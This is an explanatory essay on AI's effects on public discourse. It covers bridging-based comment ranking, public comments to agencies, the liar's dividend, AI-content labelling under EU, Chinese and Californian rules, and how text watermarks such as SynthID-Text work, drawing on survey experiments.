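Taiwan's vTaiwan project pioneered a related approach, which several public bodies have since tried. Participants vote on short statements, and software groups people who vote alike, then looks for "bridging" statements that appeal to more than one group. A simple version scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it. Suppose one group has 10,000 members and another has 500. If 95% of the large group and 10% of the small one agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.10. If 70% and 65% agree with a compromise, it scores about 0.46 and ranks higher, even though fewer people agree with it in total.

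RadicalxChange, which wants congressional offices to try such tools on their mail, argues that volume alone gains a manipulator nothing under this method, so they would have to fake diversity. But faking diversity could be easy. Suppose an operator adds 500 accounts that vote like the small group on everything except the first statement, which they all accept. This raises the small group's support for that statement from 10% to 55% and the statement's score to 0.52, which puts it ahead of the compromise. Bridging therefore still needs identity checks, as RadicalxChange partly acknowledges. It cites projects in California, Kentucky, Japan and Australia as proof that the approach works. Those projects show that governments can run such exercises, but RadicalxChange's proposed pilot would provide better evidence because it would measure staff hours saved and the accuracy of the summaries.

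### Why comments are still worth reading

Surveys and panels are poor at discovering facts that officials don't know they are missing. Suppose 200 of the region's 2 million adults live in mobile homes whose wiring can't power a heat pump. A random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them, and the survey would also have to ask about wiring. One email from a resident, even one written with a chatbot, is enough to alert the agency, which can send an electrician to check.

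US agencies do seem to use comments this way. *DOCKET* used models to analyse 42.3 million comments and estimates that about 30% bring specialised knowledge. Final rules took wording directly from 11% of the comments it matched to provisions that agencies had changed, and from 26% of the subset matched to new provisions. Agencies may have arrived at some of this wording independently.

Fan and Yao found little evidence that the EPA treated comments as votes. It revised 62% of the requirements that at least one commenter opposed and 68% of those that at least one supported, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the requirements it revised had drawn no comments, so comments can't be the main reason that rules change.

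Agencies can't get the same information by asking a model. Only 18% to 30% of the feedback that models gave on proposed rules matched points in real comments. The models' criticisms were general and included few of the citations and personal experiences found in people's comments. A model can suggest that older homes might have trouble with heat pumps, but it can't describe the wiring in a particular mobile home unless someone who has seen it has written about it.

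## The liar's dividend

The email about wiring in mobile homes helps only if officials believe it enough to send an electrician. Doubt about true evidence also helps people who want to escape blame. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) calls this advantage the liar's dividend. The paper is about deepfakes, which are realistic recordings or images fabricated with AI. Once convincing deepfakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that the recording is fake.

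*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) distinguishes two ways that dismissing real evidence as fake can work. It can make people unsure whether the evidence is real. In 2017, for example, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos from 2012 and that people should be patient. A denial can also rally supporters against the accuser, because it gives those who want to stay loyal a reason to do so, whether or not they quite believe it. The American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes" that his opponents had released to hijack a ceremony, although experts had confirmed the recordings were real. Neither man needed AI to do this, but AI may make similar claims more plausible.

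### How doubt weakens true evidence

Suppose a recording appears to show a politician taking a bribe. Let *g* be how likely the audience thought it, before the recording appeared, that the politician was corrupt. Let *f* be the probability, in the audience's view, that an innocent politician would face a forged recording like this one. For simplicity, assume that a recording always surfaces when the politician is corrupt. Recordings then appear in a share *g* of cases because the politician is guilty, and in a share (1 − *g*) × *f* because someone forged them. The audience's belief in guilt should therefore become

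*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *f*).

| Belief in guilt before the recording | After it, if *f* = 0.01 | After it, if *f* = 0.1 | After it, if *f* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 59% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 98% | 93% |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) measures the liar's dividend as the doubt that remains. In the middle row, that doubt grows from about 2% to 41%. If *f* reached 1, the recording would provide no evidence, and people's belief would stay at 30%. Politicians people used to trust gain the most, while those most people already thought corrupt gain little.

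Doubt can grow even if no one forges anything, because *f* is only what the audience believes. News reports about deepfakes can raise *f*, and so can the politician's own denial. In 2019, when few people could make a convincing fake, 90% of Americans in a survey cited by Schiff and colleagues said that altered videos and images cause confusion.

More evidence can undo much of the damage. Suppose people think an innocent politician has a 30% chance of facing a forged recording and, independently, a 30% chance of facing a forged bank statement. The chance of facing both is then 9%. Someone who initially thought the politician was 30% likely to be guilty should be about 59% sure of guilt after the recording alone and about 83% sure after seeing both. But the two items have to come from separate sources, since a person who can forge one can probably forge the other. A verifiable record of where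 a recording came from would also help.

A denial can be useful even if nobody believes it, because answering it may take more work than making it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers the International Criminal Court, where a commander shown on video giving an unlawful order could say that someone had cloned the voice. The defence can make this claim in a sentence, but the prosecution may need expert analysis to answer it.

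### Testing denials on voters

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each main party, had made offensive remarks. Most then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician. Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* quotes both denials that alleged misinformation. One cast doubt on information in general, saying "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other said that the politician's opponents "would say anything to hurt me", but that supporters knew who was really on their side.

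Other participants saw an apology, a plain denial or no response. Everyone then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

| Denial | Compared with | How people learned of the scandal | Gain in support (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casting doubt on information | No response | Text | 0.17 |
| Blaming opponents | No response | Text | 0.21 |
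| Casting doubt on information | No response | Video | Not significant in 2021 or 2022 |
| Blaming opponents | No response | Video | Not significant in 2021, 0.14 in 2022 |
| Casting doubt on information | Apology | Text | 0.10 |
| Casting doubt on information | Plain denial | Text | 0.06 (not significant) |

Lying about the scandal raised support for the politician when people had only read about it. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Blaming opponents raised support even among people from the other party, by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 among the politician's own party.

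If the theory is right that people forgive politicians because fakes are common, mentioning misinformation should help more than simply saying "I didn't do it". It helped slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance. The experiments therefore show that denying a true story helps politicians, but they don't clearly show that the spread of fakes has made it help more. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may also work better than they used to, but they can't test this with their data.

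It is also unclear whether people believed the denials. In the earlier experiments that compared a denial with silence, denials hardly changed belief in the scandal. In the last experiment, which used a more precise question, 44% of people who saw no response thought the politician "really said" the words, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a denial. Some participants may have supported the politician for fighting back, regardless of what they believed.

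A fact-check seemed to remove the benefit of lying. In the second experiment, some participants read the denial that cast doubt on information, followed by a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation that the politician had made the remarks. According to the *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, the denial alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations compared with silence, while the denial and fact-check together changed it by −0.01. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the gain from the denial was only borderline significant in that experiment. Participants also read the correction straight after the lie, whereas many people outside an experiment would never see it. Fewer than 2% of these participants clicked on links the researchers offered about spotting fakes.

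Hearing one denial did not reduce people's trust in the media compared with hearing nothing. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a denial than after an apology, but this may be because an apology confirms that the reporters were right.

### Does video still defeat a denial?

The results for video are the most likely to be out of date. Schiff and colleagues finished collecting data in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Williamson notes that convincing deepfake tools became popular only later. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and blaming opponents began to work. Blaming opponents may have begun to work for other reasons, because the 2022 experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties were strong, and recruited participants through a different company. In *Watch out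 for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), the same researchers suggest that denials of video may become more effective as people learn more about deepfakes.

The formula also supports this. Anyone could always type a false quotation, so belief in a written report already depended on trust in the publisher. Video used to be hard to forge, which kept *f* low, but AI has made forgery easier. The same applies to leaked emails and chat logs. A model can now produce a believable archive of thousands of messages, so a person exposed by a genuine leak can more plausibly claim that it is fake.

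A later experiment did find a dividend for video. For *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026), Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a false statement that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. People who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the clip was manipulated.

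These differences are large, but the experiment didn't include a group that saw no response. An apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, so it may have lowered the scores on its own. It also confirms that the clip is real, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in suspicion came from the lie. Schiff and colleagues compared denials of video only with silence, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. A proper replication would include both silence and an apology, and recruit people who could vote for the politician.

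Other recent work suggests that video remains persuasive but that party loyalty can lead people to disbelieve it. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that people often mistook genuine videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested fake scandals about an innocent politician on 2,085 people. Fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation, but text-only fakes did not. So people still give video more weight than text, which is bad for honest politicians who have to deny a fake. A result from 2021 is not enough reason to assume that a genuine video will convince the supporters of the person it shows.

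### Denials outside the laboratory

In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a leaked recording of himself and two other men as AI-generated. In a public statement, he argued that samples of their voices were easy to find and that AI could now imitate anybody, even the dead. Investigations found that the recording was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked replies to the statement and judged that 91.4% of them distrusted it. Only 1.9% accepted that AI was responsible.

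Many of the sceptics argued that AI couldn't produce the overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but would be much weaker now. Others pointed to Ardol's reputation, which fits the last row of the table above, since a denial does little for someone the audience already distrusts. But popular replies on a social network aren't a representative sample of Sudanese opinion, and the denial may have worked better on people who didn't comment.

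Mohamed also looked at replies to a fake recording from March 2024, which used a cloned voice of Sudan's army chief. Most replies (82.1%) expressed distrust of it too, but only about a tenth of the reasons given involved AI. The most common reason was distrust of the person who had posted it. Mohamed concludes that people mostly judged recordings by whether they suited their existing views. AI-generated disinformation was still limited in Sudan, but people were already using the possibility of it to reject things they didn't want to believe.

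Sometimes people call a recording a deepfake even though they aren't in it. In Gabon, a video showed the president looking healthy, and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped spur a military coup, according to Schiff and colleagues. The coup failed. Wikipedia's *Liar's dividend* describes a similar problem in the 2026 war in Iran, when AI-generated videos became so common that people also mistook real videos for fakes, including one from Israel. In March 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a "proof of life" video, in the words of a *New York Times* headline listed in the same article. This kind of doubt forces people to prove things that a recording used to settle, even though it doesn't reward a liar.

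Such cases can't show how often the tactic succeeds, because lies that work well enough to avoid being checked are never recorded as lies. Ardol's denial is known to be false because investigators checked the recording.

### Warnings and trust in true news

Warning people about AI might protect them from fakes, but it might also raise *f* and make them doubt what is true. *Echoes of Doubt* showed some of 897 Canadian adults short videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Afterwards, the viewers classified more news as false but were no better at telling true stories from false ones.

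When false stories are rare, this kind of general suspicion does more harm than good. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 stories, of which 20 are false, and a warning makes the reader reject an extra 10% of both true and false stories. The reader avoids two more false stories but wrongly rejects 98 more true ones. The trade-off would be better for someone who gets most of their news from AI content farms. A warning would be more useful if it helped people tell true stories from false ones instead of only making them warier, but the Canadian videos didn't do this.

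People who become warier may still read the news. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two quizzes. One asked which pictures in three pairs of photographs AI had generated. The other asked which countries similar photographs came from. The AI quiz was so hard that readers got only 28% of the answers right, while guessing among the four options would have gotten 25% right.

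The AI quiz raised readers' worry about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and made them slightly less trusting. Their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by 0.019 points, from about 2.9 out of a maximum of 3. Trust in public broadcasters, the tabloid *Bild* and social media platforms also fell. In an earlier summary, Campante and colleagues reported an overall fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations, which is small.

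Readers' behavior was different. The researchers tracked about 6,000 of them on the newspaper's website. In the three days after the quiz, those who had taken the AI version visited 2.5% more often than the comparison group. The increase shrank over the next two weeks and was no longer statistically significant after the fifth day. It came from people who already read the paper heavily, and light readers did not change their habits. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 3% of the AI group had cancelled, compared with about 4% of the others.

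Campante and colleagues explain these results by arguing that readers judge a newspaper against its rivals. If AI makes every source less reliable but damages a careful newspaper less than its rivals, readers can trust that newspaper a little less than before and still have more reason to use it. This would give reputable publishers a commercial reason to check their material. One of the researchers works for the newspaper studied, but the result is more credible than a survey about intentions would be, because the study assigned readers at random and recorded their actual visits.

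The loss of trust may not have lasted. A follow-up survey in February 2026 found no significant effect on concern or trust, although it used a different and much smaller sample. The quiz was about photographs, and readers may react differently to learning that they can't recognise AI-written articles. Most importantly, 94% of the participants already subscribed to a newspaper they trusted. Someone in a town with no newspaper could become just as worried but have no better source of news.

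## Labels on AI-generated text

A label is a visible notice that AI wrote or helped write a text. Labels appeal to lawmakers because few people can recognise AI writing. In experiments, however, labels have made people doubt true headlines as well as false ones, and have not measurably weakened persuasive messages. European Union law has required labels on some published text since August 2026, but it exempts private individuals, as well as publishers who have properly reviewed the text.

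### Describing a text or warning about it

Some supporters want labels to explain how a text was produced, and others want them to warn readers that it may mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of notices on social media, calls the first kind, such as "AI-generated", process-based and the second harm-based.

An "AI-generated" label can describe a text correctly and still be a bad warning. Suppose a local news site publishes an accurate flood forecast that a model wrote from official data, with this label, next to a false rumour that a person wrote. A reader who takes the label as a warning will trust the forecast less and may trust the rumour more because it has no label.

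Someone has to find out that a rumour is false before giving it a harm-based label. Process-based labels, which disclose the use of AI, take much less work because a publisher usually knows whether it used AI.

*Unspectacular Feed* summarises experiments in which two kinds of label, a plain notice of AI origin and one that mentioned harm, made people less likely to believe misleading posts. The plain notice had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and the labels that mentioned harm were better at discouraging sharing. The same drop in belief would be a drawback if the posts were true.

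### Doubt about true headlines

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) measured the effect of AI labels in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, some participants saw labels on all the AI-generated headlines, while others saw them on only half. Some also saw the label on human-written headlines, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the text.

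Labelling headlines "AI-generated" made people rate the headlines as less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling headlines "false". Participants were sceptical because they assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision.

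Such doubt is sometimes justified. The error rates that Russell and colleagues found would have given American newspaper readers good reason to trust a labelled article less. But the label can't show which articles contain errors. At those rates, readers who dismissed 100 AI-generated articles would avoid 41 with errors but also miss 59 without any.

### Labels on persuasive messages

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labelling an argument as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. They had GPT-4o write a message supporting each of four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. Few people have firm views on these subjects, so the messages had a good chance of persuading readers.

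The 1,601 American participants rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read a message about it and rated their support again. Some were told that an "expert AI model" had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no label.

On average, the messages moved opinion by 9.7 points. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed that AI wrote the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. Yet support was only 0.1 points higher with the label than without it. The 95% confidence interval for this difference ran from 1.7 points in one direction to 2.0 in the other, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the messages' effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

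The AI label did 1.0 points worse than the human expert label, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among older participants, the gap was 3.1 points and statistically significant. The comparison with no label matters more for policy, though, because most proposals would leave human-written text unlabeled.

Earlier studies had often found that people judged text less favorably when they were told AI wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But people's ratings of a text are a poor guide to how it influences them. In another study from the survey, people who learned that advice came from AI considered its source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

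Several differences could explain why the label affected headlines but not policy messages. Readers have little except the source to judge a headline by, while a policy message gives them reasons. "Expert AI model" also sounds more reliable than "AI-generated". The surrounding texts may matter too. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment in which attributing a human-written Airbnb profile to AI reduced trust only if participants thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Gallegos and colleagues' participants each read a single message, whereas the headline experiments mixed labelled and unlabelled items, as a news feed does.

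Gallegos and colleagues also corrected any factual errors in the messages before using them. People who found these accurate arguments convincing despite the label may have been right to, so the experiment can't show whether a label would protect anyone from false arguments.

### What a missing label means

Once some texts carry labels, readers may draw conclusions from the absence of one. Let *p* be the share of texts that are AI-generated and *d* the share of those that carry a label. If nobody labels human-written text, the probability that a person wrote an unlabelled text is

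(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* × *d*).

Suppose 35% of texts are AI-generated and 4% of those carry a label, close to the disclosure rate Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers. An unlabelled text then has a 66% chance of being human-written, barely more than the 65% for any text. If publishers labelled 90% of AI-generated texts, the chance would rise to about 95%.

Labels can make unlabelled text more likely to be human-written, but they can also make it slightly more likely to be deceptive AI text, because the people with most to hide are the least likely to label their texts. Suppose 350 of 1,000 texts are AI-generated and 35 of those are meant to deceive. If everyone except the deceivers labels their AI-generated texts, 315 texts have a label. The other 685 include all 35 deceptive AI texts, which make up 5.1% of unlabelled texts, compared with 3.5% of all 1,000.

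When only some items carry a warning, people tend to find the rest more credible, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. The effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) cite research in which labels on some AI content increased belief in unlabelled, misleading AI content.

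### How often platforms apply labels

Rijsbosch and colleagues also measured how often images and videos on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube lack labels. They collected 10,722 posts and had experts examine 500. Only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified on sensitive subjects had a label from the platform, and the deepfakes reached a median of 160,000 views. The researchers then uploaded their own AI-generated content, and the platforms labelled 61% of it, although it carried standard hidden signs of its origin that should have been easy for them to recognise.

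Text is harder to label automatically, because a paragraph pasted into a post has no file data for the platform to read. Unless the wording contains a watermark, the platform has to trust the author or use a detector. On a forum with little AI text, many of the comments a detector labels could have been written by people. Going by Altay and Gilardi's results, the mistaken labels would make readers doubt those comments.

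If labelling relies on authors, those who disclose AI use may lose readers to those who conceal it. Some of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite found that people engage less with labelled content, although *Unspectacular Feed* cites another in which labels made no significant difference to reported engagement.

Platforms also disagree about what needs a label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found disclosure or labelling rules at 18 social media platforms. Many of these rules cover only content that looks realistic, a test that suits images better than text. The blogging platform Medium and two art sites instead consider how much of the work AI did, each with its own threshold.

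### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in the systems' output, including text, and to offer a way to detect it. People and organisations that use these systems professionally must put a visible label on deepfakes and on AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They can leave the label off a text if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

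The European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly in the guidelines it published in July. Unless the editorial exception applies, a newspaper has to label an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision, and a lifestyle site has to label AI-written passages about diets and disease. Novels, most advertising copy and a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user need no visible label.

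Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus, a recent set of amendments to the Act, providers of AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking the systems' output, according to the law firm Cobalt. Text from before August needs no label. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and national authorities will do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

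The duty to label leaves out much of the text that worries officials. A private citizen can post AI-generated political opinions without a label, because the Act does not apply to personal use. Private correspondence doesn't count as published, so a lobbying firm that emails AI-written letters to an official may not need to label them either.

The rule does clearly cover AI content farms. One of the Commission's examples is a website that posts AI-generated articles about EU policy without deliberate human review. Many operators will probably ignore the rule, and an authority has to identify them before it can fine them. But a few hundred operators run most of the French sites that Manach found, so action against a few dozen of the largest could affect thousands of sites.

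A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026). By 18 November it had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Several Greek and Lithuanian news sites have signed the part on visible labels.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, providers must under the code watermark text of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, even though watermarks are less reliable in text than in other media. Shorter text is exempt, including many social media posts and brief comments to public bodies. For visible labels, the code includes icons that read "AI generated" and "AI modified", which publishers can place near the headline. In user tests, people found these much clearer than an icon with only the letters "AI".

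China and California also require by law that AI content be marked or disclosed. China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025 and apply to text on any subject. AI services must attach a visible notice, for example at the beginning or end of the text, and put a hidden label in the file. Users can get a copy without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves. California's AI Transparency Act does not apply to text, and a 2025 amendment set its starting date as August 2026.

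| Rule | Who must act | Does it cover text? |
|---|---|---|
| EU machine-readable mark | Providers of AI systems | Yes, except for minor edits. The code asks for no watermark in text under 200 tokens |
| EU visible label | People and organisations using AI professionally | Yes, if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest and the editorial exception doesn't apply |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and people who post AI content | Yes |
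| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users | No, only images, video and audio |

### When most writing is partly assisted

Labeling text as either AI-generated or human-written makes less sense when many texts are a mixture. The Commission's guidelines exempt spelling and grammar corrections, light polishing and machine translation from the marking duty, but not summaries or rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. When asked to correct only grammar, the models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested went well beyond it, so writers can cross this line by accident.

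A machine-translated article needs no hidden mark, but it may need a visible label if no person has reviewed it. The guidelines imply this by listing a human-reviewed translation as an example of text that qualifies for the editorial exception.

Suppose that of 1,000 articles, people wrote 200 without AI and 600 using a model only to polish the wording, and a model wrote the other 200. If every use of AI required a label, 800 articles would have one. Readers who assumed that a label means full automation, as Altay and Gilardi's participants did, would be wrong about 600 of them. If only the 200 fully generated articles had labels, readers who assumed that the other 800 were written without AI would also be wrong about 600.

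Separate icons for generated and modified text reduce this confusion, but "AI modified" could still mean anything from one rewritten paragraph to a new argument. A full sentence would be more useful, such as "A model wrote this report from a recording of the council meeting, and our editor checked the quotations." The distrust in the headline experiments came from the assumption that nobody supervised the AI, which such a sentence would correct. Publishers would have to test these sentences on readers first, since people are often confused about what AI labels mean, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues.

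### Why labels may still be worth having

Gallegos and colleagues argue that reducing persuasion shouldn't be the main reason for requiring labels. Transparency has other benefits, such as helping people decide what to read. Social media users generally value AI labels and want them on all AI-generated content. A label on an eyewitness report can also prompt readers to ask whether there was a witness.

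Labels could help search engines and researchers regardless of how readers react to them. A search engine could use them to avoid filling a page of results with AI paraphrases of the same story, and researchers could check their AI-text detectors against publishers' labels. Neither use would catch a publisher who lies, but much AI-generated text comes from businesses and newspapers that don't want to deceive anyone, and they might label it if the rules were clear and applied to their competitors too.

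Labelling rules also let regulators act against content farms without deciding what is true. To punish a site for false stories, an authority would have to examine them one by one and would risk censoring political claims. If the site has to label its articles, the authority only needs to show that AI wrote them, that they concern matters of public interest and that the operator neither labelled them nor had them properly reviewed. A site that publishes 500 articles a day under one journalist's name would find it hard to claim that a person had checked them all.

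## Watermarks and signed origin

Visible labels work only if publishers add them and nobody later removes them. Two technical methods avoid this problem. AI companies can mark everything their models write so that software can recognise it, and newspapers, ministries and other accountable sources can sign what they publish so that readers can confirm where it came from. Until nearly every AI company marks its output, readers can conclude little from the absence of a mark. Signing is useful even if only one publisher does it, but it doesn't show whether a machine wrote the text.

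### How a text watermark works

When a language model writes, software picks each token from the likely ones, normally with the help of a random number. A watermark changes how the software picks. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simple scheme in 2023, which *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) summarises. For each new token, the software

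1. combines a secret key with the preceding text, and uses the result to choose a seemingly random part of the vocabulary as favoured tokens,
2. makes the favoured tokens somewhat more probable,
3. picks a token as usual, then chooses a new set of favoured tokens for the next step.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. If the key favours "grey" at this point, the model becomes more likely to write it. A few sentences later the key may favour "overcast", and readers see nothing unusual.

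Anyone with the key can check a text later, even without access to the model. The software works out again which tokens the key favoured at each step and counts how many of them appear. Let *T* be the number of tokens in the text, *G* the number of favoured ones, and *g* the share that chance alone would produce. The standard score is

*z* = (*G* − *g* × *T*) / √(*T* × *g* × (1 − *g*)),

which measures how far the count is above chance, in standard deviations. If *T* is 200 and *g* is 0.25, an unmarked text should contain about 50 favoured tokens. A text with 80 has a *z* of about 4.9.

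An unmarked text would score that high about once in 450,000 times. The common shortcut of reading the probability off a bell curve would give once in 2 million. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that *z*-scores lead to more false positives than expected, so an exact calculation is safer. The formula also assumes that every token is a separate draw. A text that repeats one slogan 20 times repeats the same draws, so the software should count them only once.

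With these precautions, the false positive rate can be calculated and hardly depends on who wrote the text. Stiff or formulaic English is no more likely than a novelist's prose to match a secret list. Detectors that judge by wording lack this guarantee and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, according to *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). *TextSeal* (2026) describes a reliable false positive rate as essential for any legal use, where a mistake can amount to a wrongful accusation.

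### Short and predictable text

The signal grows with the square root of the text's length, so it is much weaker in a short post than in an article. It is also weak in predictable text. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model has no real choice after "2 + 2 =", so the key can't influence the result without making it wrong. The table assumes that favoured tokens make up 40% of the words where the model has a choice and 25% where it has none.

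| Marked text | Tokens | Favoured tokens | *z* | Chance that an unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short post, free wording | 50 | 20 | 2.4 | 1.4% |
| Short article, free wording | 200 | 80 | 4.9 | 1 in 450,000 |
| Short article, half the words fixed | 200 | 65 | 2.4 | 1% |
| Long article, half the words fixed | 800 | 260 | 4.9 | 1 in 900,000 |

A text in which half the words are fixed must be four times as long to give the same *z*. The same is true when a person wrote half the text, which is a serious limitation now that so many people write with AI. Researchers are working on ways to estimate what share of a text carries a mark, for example in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026).

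Weather reports are a good example of the problem. They were the articles that American newspapers most often generated with AI, and they consist largely of place names, numbers and stock phrases. A watermark would be easier to find in an opinion article of the same length.

### Google's SynthID-Text

Companies could strengthen the signal by favouring the chosen tokens more heavily, but *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains that this makes the text worse. Dathathri and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which uses a knockout tournament to avoid that trade-off.

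The software combines the key with the last four tokens and uses the result to give every candidate word a random score of 0 or 1. It then draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. In the full version, the software compares many candidates in pairs over a series of rounds, with new scores for each round. The experiments generally used 30 rounds. To check a text, the software averages the scores of its words. An unmarked text should average about 0.5.

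Suppose the model assigns equal probability to "grey" and "overcast". In a single round, the two draws produce different words half the time. When they differ, at least one word has a score of 1 in three cases out of four, so the winner scores 0.75 on average. When the draws match, the average is 0.5. Overall, the chosen word scores 0.625 on average. If "grey" were the only possible word, the average would be 0.5 and the word would carry no watermark.

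Averaged over all possible random scores, "grey" still appears half the time, as it would without a watermark. Google tested whether users noticed any difference by sending a random share of real questions to a marked version of its Gemini chatbot and an equal number to an unmarked one. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both well within what chance would produce. In a smaller test, raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side saw no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities. Watermarking slowed a small model by about half a percent.

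These tests are strong evidence that marking need not make answers worse, but the live trial didn't measure how well the mark survives copying and editing. The version Google chose also makes different answers to the same question somewhat less varied, because the same key influences every conversation. A reader can't see this from one answer, but it matters if thousands of people ask a chatbot for a letter about the same road.

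A watermark that leaves the model's probabilities intact can carry only limited information, because it can use only the choices that the model leaves open. A choice between two equally likely words can hold at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. If the model gives one of them a 99% probability, the choice can hold only about a twelfth of a bit. Adding more layers of watermarking doesn't remove this limit. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that the signal in each layer is bound to weaken in all existing schemes that combine several layers without distorting the text.

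### Who marks text, and who can check it

Google began watermarking text from the Gemini app and website in 2024, as Google DeepMind announced, and released the method for others to use later that year (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). Anthropic's Claude models now use a version of Google's method. OpenAI announced its own, textGrain, in October 2026. The main reason for these recent additions was the European Union's requirement to mark AI output, which has covered existing services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude since 2 December, as Jonniaux reports in *AI Act* (2026).

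| Company | Text it marks | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Text from the Gemini app and website | The public detector is for images, video and audio |
| Anthropic | Text from new Claude models and many older ones, worldwide, including through cloud partners | Approved organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and text from some models in its developer service if the customer switches marking on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

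The details come from Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. A student in Lyon who drafts an essay with ChatGPT gets marked text by default, but OpenAI's developer service leaves the mark off unless the user asks for it. This leaves a large gap, because an operator who wants thousands of articles a day will probably use the developer service.

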